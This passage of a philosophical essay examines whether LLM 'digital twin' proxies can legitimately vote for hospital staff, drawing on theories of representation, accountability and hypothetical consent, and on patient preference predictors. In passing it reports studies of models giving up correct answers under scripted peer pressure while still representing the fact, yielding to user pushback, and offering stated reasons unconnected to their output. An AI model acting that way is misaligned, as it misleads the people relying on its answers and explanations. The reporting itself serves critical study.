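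Questions like the triage rule have no answer key, so nobody can check the proxy's changes of view in this way. The next best check is to compare them with real people's changes, and so far the results are poor. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) asked models to judge how real arguments would affect people's beliefs, and every model's judgments agreed only slightly with what the people reported. Rosa's proxy may therefore be persuaded by an argument that would not persuade her.

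A proxy's final answer also doesn't always show whether an argument changed its view. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers unanimously gave a wrong answer to a factual question, and some agents dropped their correct answers to match. The researchers examined the models' internal activity and found that in three of the four models, agents that gave in still represented the fact behind their original answer. People also go along with a group while privately disagreeing, but they can tell a friend afterwards or vote differently in a secret ballot.

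### What averaging repairs

A common remedy is to ask each proxy several times, varying the wording and the order of the options, and take the majority or average answer. Fulay and colleagues used five versions of their delegate prompt partly for this reason. If each answer independently has a 15 percent chance of being wrong, taking the majority of five lowers the chance of a wrong vote to about 2.7 percent. In the hospital example, the average count for the triage rule would rise from 114 to about 119, close to the true 120.

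Averaging over versions of a question can also remove some effects of its form, if the versions push the answers in opposite directions. When users pushed back, several of Huang and Zhang's models became more likely to answer "no", however the question was phrased. Such a model would tend to oppose the triage rule if the ballot asked whether Rosa accepts it, and to support the rule if the ballot asked whether she rejects it. Asking both questions and averaging the results cancels much of this error, but not all of it if the answers to one version are already almost all "no", because they can't move much further.

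Disagreement between a proxy's answers to different wordings is useful. If Rosa's proxy votes yes on three wordings and no on two, the hospital learns that her record doesn't settle the question. A single majority vote would hide this, so the hospital should keep all five answers and ask Rosa.

Averaging answers across five wordings can't correct an error that appears in all of them, such as when a model leans towards its own default stance or draws the same wrong conclusion from Rosa's appraisal each time. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) describes differences between equivalent prompts as systematic, so the average can be biased even across a large set of wordings if whoever wrote them preferred certain phrases.

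Pressure from management is an error of this kind when the sentence expressing it appears at the top of every version, and averaging can then make the result worse. Suppose the pressure switches 16 opponents' proxies to supporting the rule, which raises the count from 120 to 136, and random flips then change 15 percent of all the votes. The average count falls to about 125, so the rule fails. If the hospital averages away the random flips, the count rises back towards 136 and the rule passes, although only 120 people support it.

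Huang and Zhang's control suggests a better check. The hospital could run the vote twice, with and without management's sentence, asking each proxy enough times to average out random variation. Comparing the results would show how many votes the sentence had produced and whose they were. With only 16 names, someone could then telephone those people.

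## Speaking for people who never appointed the proxy

Anyone who telephoned those 16 people would have to explain the proxies, since none of them asked for one and most would be hearing about theirs for the first time. Even if the proxies predicted every vote correctly and ignored management's encouragement, the staff could still ask who appointed the proxies.

An *unappointed proxy* speaks for people who did not ask for it. A company's management might set one up, as might a city council that wants to know how residents would vote on a tram line, or a developer that sells panels of simulated consumers. Political theorists disagree about whether such a proxy can represent anyone, and the theories that allow it make it surprisingly easy to qualify as a representative.

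### Authority first

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes compared a representative to an actor on a stage, who speaks words that belong to somebody else. He called the owner of the words the *author*, and said that an actor who has the author's permission acts with *authority*. An agreement made with authority binds the author as though the author had made it in person. If the actor only pretends to have permission, the agreement binds only the actor.

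Under this rule, the yes from Rosa's proxy counts as management's, so even if 134 proxies accept the triage rule, only management has agreed to it.

Hobbes allowed representatives for those who cannot authorize one. In his examples, a guardian may speak for a child and an overseer for a bridge or a hospital, with authority from whoever governs the child or owns the property. Management can therefore name someone to speak for the hospital. But Rosa is neither a child nor hospital property, so only she can give permission to speak for her.

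Management might reply that Rosa gave permission when she signed her contract, which has a clause about staff consultation. Hobbes would give this reply some support, since he thought that anyone who freely joins an assembly has tacitly agreed to accept what its majority decides, and that even a promise made out of fear can be binding. But permission that is so easy to obtain gives Rosa very little protection. If she signed before the hospital had any language models, she can hardly have meant to let one vote for her.

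Pitkin found a related weakness in theories that define a representative by authorization alone. Under these theories, the representative gains rights, and the people represented become responsible for what the representative does. Accountability theorists reverse this by defining a representative as someone who must eventually answer to the people represented. Both kinds of theory are about how representation begins or ends, so the formalistic view they share has no standard for what a representative does in between.

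A public body can come closer than a private developer to having authority. If residents elected the city council, and the council set up the proxies after a public debate, a chain of authorization runs from the residents to the proxies, much as one runs from voters to a judge appointed by an elected government. A developer who builds simulated residents from purchased data has no such chain. Even so, electing a councillor doesn't authorize her to fill in voters' ballot papers, so the council's proxies might reasonably advise it but could not vote in a referendum.

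### When an audience is enough

Hobbes's test excludes some people we ordinarily call representatives. A dictatorship's ambassador sits at the United Nations even though nobody in his country voted for him or the dictator. Rehfeld's general theory of representation (2006) covers these cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it, someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. The other delegations accept the ambassador, so under this theory he represents his country.

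In the hospital, the relevant audience is presumably the committee that counts the votes. Once the committee accepts the proxies, Rosa's proxy represents her, even though she doesn't know it exists. If the union took the case to a tribunal that refused to recognize the proxies, they would represent the staff before the committee but not before the tribunal.

This sounds outrageous only if calling someone a representative implies approval. The ambassador does represent his country, though he may have no right to. The audience view explains how people recognize representatives, but not whether those representatives are legitimate.

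Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, starts from the person who says that somebody represents somebody else. This *maker* presents a *subject* to an *audience* as standing for an *object*. The object is a portrait of an actual person or group, the *referent*. Here management is the maker, the language model is the subject, the portrait of a nurse with too many alerts is the object, the actual Rosa is the referent, and the committee is the audience. Separating the maker from the subject is useful for thinking about proxies because it shows that management, not the model, initiates the claim that the model represents Rosa.

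Saward thinks nobody ever fully achieves representation, because any claim to represent people is open to dispute. In the British election of 2005, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed voters as deeply worried about immigration, but the results didn't support his claim. Voters can always ask, in Saward's words, "who are you to tell me what I want?" Howard's voters could do this because he made the claim to them. Management makes its claim about Rosa to a committee while she is asleep, so she has no opportunity to dispute it, although she has every right to.

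Saward also suspects that people state a representative claim openly when it is unfamiliar and leave it implicit when they can rely on a familiar institution. "Staff accepted the rule by 136 votes to 64" relies on the familiarity of ballots. Someone reading the minutes a year later would probably not notice that the sentence is management's claim about what 200 people think. An honest version would be something like "our software predicts that 136 of our staff would accept the rule, and we haven't asked them."

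*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* argues that people can exist before anyone represents them and still be partly shaped by being represented. Rosa was a nurse with opinions before the twin portrayed her as someone who dislikes alerts, so a representative can fail to respond to her. Treating representation as nothing but claims can hide this failure, because if claims help create the people they describe, there may seem to be nothing for a claim to get wrong.

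### Representatives who didn't want the role

Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, tries to say what uninvited representatives owe the people they speak for, which neither Rehfeld nor Saward attempts. She studies people who speak or act for others on public questions without being formally elected or selected, from Martin Luther King during the Montgomery bus boycott to someone who represents others at a council meeting because they happen to be free that evening.

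On Salkin's account, someone becomes an informal representative when an audience treats them as one. If a woman complains to the council about the noise outside her own window, and the councillors take this as the complaint of the whole street, she now represents her neighbours, even if she doesn't want to or never finds out. Salkin calls this conscription. It gives the woman power, since what she says next will affect what the council believes about everyone on the street, and this power brings a duty to take due care not to harm her neighbours' interests. Salkin also discusses duties to consult the people represented, to be open with them, to tolerate dissent and to welcome criticism. These duties can give way to weightier considerations, and a conscript may have reasonable grounds for rejecting some of them. The councillors also have duties, because they conscripted her.

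Rosa's proxy looks like a conscript too, since an audience treats it as speaking for her and it has no say in that. But once the woman at the council meeting learns that the councillors took her to be speaking for her neighbours, she can ask the neighbours what they want, or tell the councillors that she spoke only for herself. She would feel bad if her neighbours lost their parking spaces because of her. A model can print a disclaimer, and a developer can program it to send out questionnaires. But on the usual view of duties, the model can't owe Rosa anything, because only someone we can reasonably blame for neglecting a duty can have one.

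These duties fall most obviously on the people who deploy the model. Management created the model, and its committee is the audience that treats the model as speaking for Rosa, so management has the duties of both roles. It also has none of a conscript's excuses, because the role did not come as a surprise.

The developer of the underlying model and the supplier that built the twins also have some responsibility. If the developer knows that its model tends to give way to a confident user, it should tell its customers. If the supplier drops half of Rosa's record to save money, the supplier is at fault. But when several organizations share responsibility, each can easily refer Rosa to the next, and none takes it. A sensible rule is that whoever decides to count the output as her vote must answer to her, and can then take any complaints to the supplier.

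Salkin's work also suggests a limit on what an uninvited representative may do. In 1895 Booker T. Washington promised an Atlanta audience, which included white southerners, that "you shall have at all times the patient, sympathetic help of my race". He offered concessions for all Black Americans, who had not elected him, and W. E. B. Du Bois became a persistent critic. A speaker has the power to concede in fact if the audience acts on the concession. Salkin distinguishes this from the moral power to concede, which she discusses among the powers a group gives a representative by authorizing them.

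Accepting the triage rule is a concession, because it gives up the nurses' access to the risk estimates. By Salkin's distinction, an unappointed proxy has the power to concede in fact, but nobody has given it the moral power. It could still raise an objection. A mistaken objection wastes a phone call, whereas a mistaken concession takes away something Rosa uses every night. Mistaken objections do less harm only if the hospital treats objections as reasons to ask the people being represented. If it counted them as votes, mistaken objections could defeat a rule that most of the staff wanted.

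### Who answers for the proxy

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge divides accountability into the power to punish a representative and the representative's duty to give an account. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two ways of giving an account. In *narrative* accountability, the explanation goes one way, as when the United States Supreme Court publishes an opinion. In *deliberative* accountability, representatives and the people they represent question each other and find out whether they still agree.

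A language model is good at producing explanations. Rosa's proxy already gives a reason for its vote, but at present that reason goes to management. The hospital could easily add a chat window where Rosa could question the proxy at any hour. However, even a convincing reason may have had little to do with the vote, because a model writes its reasons in the same way that it writes everything else.

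Punishment is harder to arrange. A union official who misreported Rosa's views could lose her post and her colleagues' respect, but the model has neither to lose. Management can delete or replace the proxy, which may improve the next vote, but this no more punishes the proxy than replacing faulty equipment punishes the equipment.

A defender of proxies could answer that punishment matters less than people think. Mansbridge herself criticizes the assumption that representatives must be kept in line by threats. On her *selection model*, people do better to choose a representative who already wants what they want, and then rely mostly on explanations, with sanctions in the background. The defender could say that a hospital has no need to threaten a proxy if it has tested its proxies carefully and chosen one that follows people's views faithfully.

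This argument works well for Rosa's union official, whom she helped to choose. The selection model depends on principals choosing someone whose aims match their own, but here management does the choosing and wants the rule. Even if management chose carefully, it would at best find a language model whose answers satisfy its own tests.

If the proxy can't suffer consequences for its mistakes, somebody else has to. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane (2005) list seven ways of constraining powerful organizations that people can't vote out. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the list, which was written with international bodies in mind but also fits a hospital fairly well. The last column of the table below applies it to the triage vote.

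| Kind of accountability | How it works | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors remove subordinates or limit their discretion | Directors, over the managers who ran the vote |
| Supervisory | One organization oversees another | A health regulator, over the hospital group |
| Fiscal | Funders restrict or withhold money | Whoever pays for the hospital |
| Legal | Courts impose penalties | A court, if the law covers the case and someone brings it |
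| Market | Investors and customers go elsewhere | The hospital, as the supplier's customer |
| Peer | Similar organizations assess one another | Other hospitals that use digital twins |
| Public reputational | An organization fears for its good name | Staff, the union and journalists |

Rosa has no power of her own under most of these. She can complain to a regulator, a court or a newspaper, but only if she knows there is something to complain about.

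Rosa may never find out that a proxy spoke for her. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* points out that other people constantly make decisions that affect us, and that we usually hear of them only when they are final. An unappointed proxy can make this worse. If Rosa misses a staff meeting, the minutes show that she was absent, but if a proxy votes for her, they show a vote from Rosa. Anyone checking whether the night staff had a say will then conclude that they did.

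Supplying the data also gives people no continuing control over a simulation. Low and colleagues observe that researchers who simulate people typically involve them only to collect training data and are not accountable to them afterwards. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) uses the term "shadow twins" for simulations built from data that people never meaningfully agreed to provide. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation generally requires organizations to inform people before using their personal data for a new purpose. That would help Rosa if the notice were specific. A notice that the hospital "analyses staff data to improve consultation" would not tell her that a simulation of her had voted.

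A useful notice would reach Rosa before the votes are counted. It would tell her that she has a proxy, what records it uses, how it is set to vote and why, and whom to call if it is wrong. Sending two hundred of these notices would cost the hospital almost nothing. The weakness of the whole arrangement is that if the hospital can send Rosa this notice, it can also ask her to vote herself.

When simulated people don't correspond to real individuals, the developer has no one to write to. A developer who simulates 1,000 invented nurses and reports that "nurses accept the rule" is making a claim about all real nurses, but no real nurse can find her own proxy and correct it. The best substitute is probably to publish the method and the predictions so that nurses' organizations can dispute them.

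### Predicting people instead of asking them

Accountability might not be enough even if it worked. Lazar and Manuali want language models kept away from formal democratic decisions, and one of their arguments doesn't depend on the models making mistakes. It concerns societies like ours, where power and money are very unequal and people disagree deeply about morality and politics.

The argument has two parts. The first is that some of the democratic process is valuable in itself, and automating it would lose that value even if the decisions stayed the same. The second is that people need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile their competing interests and values, and a model's predictions should not replace those procedures.

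Suppose the hospital staff vote on the rule and it fails with 120 votes. Now suppose nobody votes, and perfect proxies produce the same count. When the staff vote, the 120 supporters know they lost to colleagues they could have tried to persuade. When the proxies decide, the supporters learn by email that a program has calculated that they lost. They might accept this if they trusted the program, but they have less reason to think their colleagues turned them down, because no colleague did anything.

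How widely the argument applies depends on which parts of a process are valuable in themselves, and people can reasonably disagree about that. A national election surely has such parts, but a poll about the colour of the alert icons surely doesn't, and predicting its result would wrong nobody. The triage rule is somewhere in between. Hospital management may be entitled to impose the rule without a vote, but then it can do so and take the blame. Using proxies adds nothing to that right, and it makes the staff look as if they share the responsibility.

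The best defence of unappointed proxies compares them with what would otherwise happen. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* argues that representative democracy exists because we can't all be in the room for every decision. The usual remedies also have drawbacks, since broad participation, meaningful discussion and political equality often trade off against one another, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*.

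If 40 of the 200 staff come to a consultation meeting and 30 of them work days, management will hear mostly from the day staff. A rough prediction of what the other 160 think could be fairer than ignoring them. The case for prediction is stronger for people who can't come, such as the patients the assistant will rank next month, some of whom will arrive unconscious. Managers will guess what these patients would want with or without a proxy, but a proxy at least puts the guess in writing, where a patients' group can find and object to it.

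Salkin's examples support this defence. Undocumented migrants can't vote, and few politicians will risk their careers for registered sex offenders who can't find anywhere legal to live. Unelected people sometimes speak up for such groups, and it would be perverse to tell them to stop until those groups elect them.

Some of the best-known proposals for AI proxies give less support to unappointed proxies than they seem to. The proxy imagined in AI Frontiers follows every issue and casts its user's votes. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would give each citizen an AI delegate, but the citizen would decide how much freedom it has and could step in at any time. Being able to instruct and dismiss a proxy answers many of the objections above. Lavi says the most pressing worry about her idea is that somebody powerful would have to build the system and then give up power over it. Her only reply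 is a version of Pascal's wager, that a small chance of a much better politics is worth taking. The hospital's scheme doesn't offer that chance, because management keeps control of the proxies.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* proposes party twins, an alternative for very large groups that needs no data from citizens and doesn't invent a vote for each person. Voters chose the people behind a party's record, so a claim about what the party would accept has some connection to authority, although the party could still disown it. For the hospital, the equivalent would be a model of the union's published positions, which union officials could correct.

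Recent critics mostly accept that simulation can be useful but worry that it will replace consultation. *Cognitive Digital Twins* warns that institutions may prefer simulated people because real participation would be slower, more expensive or more resistant. Speed and expense are ordinary reasons for a shortcut, but avoiding resistance is a bad one, because much of the value of consulting people is that they can resist. *Computing Consensus* (2026) criticizes technologists who claim that AI can save democracy and who treat democracy as a computing problem suited to language models. The hospital wants to avoid a vote in which 80 people would say no, which is not a computing problem.

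Proxies also keep people from discovering one another. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on randomly chosen assemblies and reasoned debate, and should ask how AI affects lasting publics, the groups through which citizens act together. Salkin makes a related point that one benefit of informal representatives is that they can show people that they share an interest. Labour organizers have long done this. The 80 opponents of the triage rule include night nurses who each think they are the only one who depends on the estimates. If they voted in person, they would probably talk about the rule at handover and find out that others do too. If their proxies vote for them, only the hospital learns how many of them there are.

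In the defenders' best cases, the hospital doesn't need to count anything as a vote. It could publish the objections its proxies predict, say that they are predictions, and invite the staff to a meeting at the end of the night shift. Some nurses would come because they recognized their own complaint, and Rosa might come to explain that the program had predicted hers incorrectly.

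## Whether predicted assent has any of the force of consent

*Predicted assent* is a forecast that a person would agree to something, made without asking them. Suppose the program had correctly predicted Rosa's objection and the votes of the other 199 staff. The hospital would then know how everyone would vote on the triage rule, and management might reasonably wonder why it should still hold the vote. The answer depends on what consent does and how much of that a forecast can do.

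### What consent does

Consent changes what other people may do. The philosopher David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, quotes examples from the legal theorist Heidi Hurd in which consent turns a theft into a gift and a trespass into a dinner party. Consent is an example of what philosophers call a *normative power*, the ability to change people's rights and duties by choosing to. Promising is another. If Rosa promises to meet her colleague Tom at noon, she creates a duty to meet him then.

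Consent is usually valid whatever the person's reasons for giving it. If Rosa lends Tom her car, he may drive it whether she did so out of kindness or because she hoped he would fill the tank. A vote is a similar but smaller power, since one vote rarely settles anything. It counts because the voter cast it. An election official who learns that a neighbour filled in Rosa's ballot will discard it, even if the neighbour marked the box she would have marked.

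The power to consent has no effect until someone uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which doesn't quench anyone's thirst. Suppose Tom has a program that has never been wrong about Rosa. It predicts that she would lend him her car, so he takes it while she is asleep. The prediction is true, but she may still be angry. Enoch mentions a similar case, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book but would resent your borrowing it without asking. A perfect program would predict both the agreement and the resentment. Tom learns from the prediction only what would have happened if he had asked.

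Consenting to a rule also weakens a person's later complaints about it. If Rosa votes for the rule and then complains that it makes her nights harder, her colleagues can fairly remind her of her vote. If a program only predicted her vote, "you would have voted for it" is a much weaker reply.

### A contract that nobody made

The best-known objection to hypothetical agreements is in the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's 1973 article *The Original Position*. John Rawls had defended two principles of justice partly by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin accepted for the sake of argument that they would, but wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all" and asked why this choice should matter to people who had never made it.

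An actual contract is a reason in itself, separate from the reasons people had for signing it. If someone misjudges his own interests and signs a bad contract, it may still be fair to hold him to it. A hypothetical contract adds nothing to the reasons people would have had for making it. In Dworkin's example, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. He would certainly have agreed to the suggestion before the game, but this only shows that it is so fair and sensible that nobody without money on the hand would oppose it. The first player could have made that point without mentioning an agreement.

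In Dworkin's other example, a man doesn't know on Monday what his painting is worth and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. His willingness to accept $100 on Monday doesn't justify a court in making him sell at that price on Wednesday. Rosa's proxy works from old surveys and an appraisal interview, so its yes may accurately predict only what she would have said before she saw a doctor come running because of a risk estimate.

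Our imaginary forecast avoids this problem because it predicts what Rosa would say today. Dworkin himself makes an exception for a case like that. If a doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, and has every reason to think he would agree to a transfusion, this helps to justify the transfusion even if the man later changes his religion and condemns the doctor. Unlike the poker player and the owner of the painting, who refuse when someone tries to hold them to an agreement, the unconscious man was inclined to accept the transfusion when the doctor gave it. Dworkin says the man "has lost nothing by not being consulted", because he would have consented.

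This exception helps management more than anything else in Dworkin's article. If Rosa would vote yes this morning, management can ask what she loses when nobody consults her. She loses the chance to ask how the rule works at night, to bargain for an exception, or to say no after all. Perhaps she would not have used any of these chances, as the forecast implies, but they were still hers. The unconscious man had no such chances to lose. So Dworkin's explanation seems to require both that the man would have agreed and that nobody could ask him, since without the second condition it would also excuse Tom for taking the car.

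### Living by your values and having the last word

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can matter more than Dworkin's argument allows, but he first addresses another objection. Suppose a doctor may give an unconscious woman a transfusion because she would consent to it, and she would consent because she wants to go on living. Then her wish to go on living seems to justify the transfusion by itself, and her hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the justification.

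Enoch replies that people might accept a transfusion for many reasons, such as fear of death, obedience to doctors, or a philosophy paper they want to finish. If the doctor may go ahead in all of these cases, then what they have in common is that the patient would consent. He compares this to solubility, which several physical structures can produce. A biologist may explain something better by saying that a substance is soluble than by describing its structure. Enoch claims only that hypothetical consent could still matter despite the objection. His reply works best for a question like "would she agree if she were conscious?", which concerns the actual person. It works less well for "would she agree if she were rational?", because that is close to asking whether there are good reasons to agree.

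To find out when hypothetical consent matters, Enoch compares several patients who need a transfusion to survive. One refuses because her religion, Christian Science, forbids it. Another refuses because he is terrified of needles. Two more are unconscious but would have refused, one for each of these reasons. A fifth is also unconscious but would have accepted. Enoch thinks a doctor may treat the fifth patient and the unconscious one who fears needles. He isn't sure about the others, but he is confident that treating the unconscious Christian Scientist is more troubling than treating the unconscious man who fears needles.

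Both would have said no, so a forecast of their answers can't explain this difference. Enoch's explanation is that the woman's faith is part of who she takes herself to be, so treating her against it attacks something central to her life, whereas the man would probably be glad to lose his fear.

He then distinguishes two reasons to care about people's autonomy. *Nonalienation* is the concern that people should be able to live by their own deep commitments, and *sovereignty* is the concern that some decisions are theirs to make. Enoch imagines asking his daughter for the salt at dinner and her refusing because she is worried about his health. Salt has nothing to do with his deepest values, but what goes on his dinner is for him to decide, and she can't justify refusing by arguing that he would agree with her under other conditions. In the much more serious case of sex, knowing that someone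 would have said yes under other conditions could not override their actual no.

Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can partly substitute for actual consent when the concern is nonalienation, but not when the concern is sovereignty. This explains fairly well why people have mixed feelings about hypothetical consent. However, the argument relies on intuitions about cases, and a reader who doesn't share them has little reason to accept it.

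Enoch's argument also gives less support to forecasts than it may appear to. He would treat an unconscious man who fears needles even if an accurate forecast showed that the man would refuse. The patient's deeper commitments matter in that case, and the forecast is useful only as evidence of them. The best test is a case in which the two conflict. Enoch considers an unconscious Christian Scientist whose faith would have failed him, so that he would have asked for blood. Enoch suspects that both the commitment and the forecast count, but he isn't sure what to say about this man. So a forecast of someone's answer may carry some weight of its own, but even the most careful defender of that view is unsure about the case that would show it.

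In Rosa's case, the main concern is sovereignty. Management promised to adopt the rule only if enough of the staff accepted it, which gives each of them a say. Nonalienation may also matter. Perhaps Rosa thinks of a nurse as the person who makes doctors listen, and taking away the estimates would make it harder for her to be that person. The hospital would learn something important about the rule from a forecast that revealed this, but Rosa would still not have used her say. Enoch also notes that we may not want the state to diagnose its citizens' deep commitments. Many nurses would feel the same about their employer.

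### The patient who cannot answer

Doctors have a much better reason to rely on forecasts, because their patients may be unable to answer. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, write that nearly every clinical ethicist has at some point asked, "What would they say, if we could talk to them right now?" Under the standard of *substituted judgement*, whoever decides for an incapacitated patient should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that we ought to act on that decision. A better forecast helps only with the factual question.

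Most people never write an advance directive, a document that sets out the treatment they would want if they could not decide for themselves, and the directives that exist often don't cover the situation that arises. The decision then usually falls to a relative. To find out how well relatives predict, researchers describe an imaginary medical situation to someone who is able to decide, ask what treatment they would want, and compare the answer with the relative's prediction. According to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), relatives and other surrogates are rarely right more than 68 percent of the time. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which is hard to reconcile with 68 percent, since guessing whether someone would accept a treatment is right half the time. But relatives are wrong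 often enough to cause concern, and many find the responsibility very distressing.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, they wanted to ask large numbers of people about their backgrounds, health and values, and which treatments they would want in imaginary situations. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what a particular patient would want. If 90 percent of unmarried 34-year-old men with degrees prefer one treatment to another, the simplest version would predict with 90 percent confidence that an unconscious man of that description prefers it too. Rid and Wendler intended the predictor mainly to help relatives and doctors.

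### Evidence about other people

Many people are uneasy about using predictions to decide for patients, even if the predictions are accurate. John (2018), in *Messy autonomy*, shares this unease in matters of life and death. On a strong version of his view, anyone deciding for a patient should use only the reasons and evidence that the patient would have used. A man deciding whether to have an operation doesn't ask what other unmarried graduates would do, so on this view their choices shouldn't be used to decide for him.

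In *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (2018), the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin connects this unease to an old puzzle in law. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company operates 99 percent of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company operates the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the Red Bus Company. In a civil case, Jane only has to show that her claim is more likely than not, so it seems she should win against the Blue Bus Company. But most American courts would rule against her. They want evidence about this particular bus, and they would still want it if the company's share were 99.9 percent.

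Sharadin then describes a medical version, stressing that nobody has proposed it. You write an advance directive refusing extensive palliative care in exactly your current situation. The hospital's ethics board calculates a 99.94 percent chance that someone with your characteristics would prefer to have it, decides that you must have been mistaken about your own preferences, and gives you the care. You can't complain that this makes you less likely to get what you want, because people do make mistakes about their preferences, and Sharadin can raise the percentage until the board is more reliable than you are. Many people will still feel that you have a complaint. Sharadin concludes that if the courts are right to be troubled by bare statistics, hospitals should be troubled too, and that if the worry is confused in one case, it is probably confused in the other.

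The medical example is persuasive partly because of the directive. You made a decision while you were able to, and the board overruled it, which is a matter of sovereignty however good the statistics are. If a patient never wrote a directive, the board has no decision to overrule. John's worry still applies to that patient, but it is less serious.

Group statistics can also misrepresent a person's wishes. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes this partly to cultural differences and partly to historical mistrust. A model that learned this pattern might treat a Black woman's distrust of hospitals as a wish for resuscitation.

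### A predictor built from the patient's own words

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor designed to answer this objection. It would be a language model fine-tuned on material about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records, recorded conversations with doctors, and answers to questionnaires about treatment. Patients could also play phone games that asked them to choose between, say, a longer life and a more comfortable one. In the paper's example, a 26-year-old woman is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on demographics might predict that most young women like her would refuse it, while a model trained on her own writing might give a high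 probability that she would want it.

Critics also object that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's preference. Earp and colleagues reply that we don't demand this of relatives. If a patient told her brother last week that she would refuse a certain treatment, he could report this without knowing why, and hardly anyone would think he had failed to respect her autonomy. This seems right if he is reporting her decision. It is less clear that the reply covers a model that predicts, from her emails, a decision she never made.

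Another objection is that patients may care how others reach a decision about them. Someone might hate having a program search her old social media posts, even if it predicted her choice correctly. Earp and colleagues answer that people should be able to choose whether to have a predictor and what it may read. They add that only 21.8 percent of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what the patient wants. A predictor's forecasts carry more authority when the patient has agreed to it in advance, but that added authority comes from her actual consent to the arrangement.

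Personal data doesn't remove the difficulty of choosing a model. Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, asks which facts about a patient a predictor should use and how to weight them, and points out that there may be several equally reasonable answers. He was writing about group statistics, but a personalized model raises the same questions. If a model that gives more weight to the young woman's health records predicts no, and one that gives more weight to her emails predicts yes, whoever chooses the model also decides her treatment.

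Georg Starke and colleagues published the first working test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, in 2025. They used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The participants were over 50, according to TUM's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* One model used demographics, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third also had richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted the answers better than the participants' partners did, and the best was 70.6 percent accurate.

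This is encouraging for supporters, but it covers one question about an imagined emergency. The figure needs to be compared with the score of a program that gives everyone the most common answer. The models were also not language models trained on patients' writing. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reported in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype of their own design.

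They are optimistic about accuracy partly because of the digital twins that Park and colleagues built from interviews, and they suggest that something like 85 percent accuracy would be much better than most relatives manage. But the 85 percent is measured relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, while the 68 percent for relatives is the share of answers they got right. The survey questions were also not about medical treatment. So the comparison does not show that a personalized predictor would be more accurate than a relative.

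Even a good test would leave some doubt about whether a program can predict a patient's choices. Researchers can't check a forecast with a patient who dies, and a patient who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. They can compare forecasts with what healthy people say about imaginary situations, but people may choose differently in real ones. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30 percent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that are hard to predict. A program could correctly predict what a patient would have said at one time and still be wrong about what she would say months later.

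In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues also say they want to find the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, rather than predict the exact choice the patient would make. They would therefore give medicine through a drip to someone who would have refused it only because of a morbid fear of needles. Enoch says much the same about the unconscious man who fears needles. But a predictor with this aim does not always forecast assent, because it may recommend a treatment that the actual patient would have refused.

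In their scheme, the doctor still needs permission from whoever has legal authority to decide for the patient. The prediction doesn't give that permission, but it is one of the things that person considers. They want predictors to support decisions, with relatives and medical staff responsible for the outcome. Some writers would let an accurate predictor replace the family, but that would change who has authority, and a predictor's accuracy can't settle who should have it.

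### Asleep and unconscious

Rosa was asleep when her proxy voted, so for a few hours she, like the bleeding man, could not answer. But the hospital can wait for her. By the evening she will be awake and able to read a message, and until then the nurses will go on seeing the estimates as they do now. Waiting for the bleeding man to answer would also be a decision, and probably the one he would least want.

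The alternatives to a forecast also differ. Doctors who ignore a patient's predictor must rely on a relative, who may well be wrong, or, if there is no relative, on their own judgement of what is good for a stranger, whereas management can ignore Rosa's proxy and ask Rosa. A proxy that was right 95 percent of the time would be a great improvement on a relative's guess, but still a poor substitute for asking her.

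Some staff are in a situation closer to the patient's. Suppose a nurse is on a research ship and cannot receive messages, and the hospital must change the rule tonight because a fault is showing patients' data to visitors. A forecast of her view is much better than nothing. The hospital should still record the change as its own decision and ask her when she returns, because it will then be able to reach her.

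People often act on predicted assent in small matters. Enoch mentions gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake them at the last stop. Nobody can get permission first, because asking would wake them. The touch is trivial, almost everyone would welcome it, and the passenger can object a second later. Changing what 200 nurses, porters and others may know about their patients has none of these features.

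### Permission, evidence and reasonable rejection

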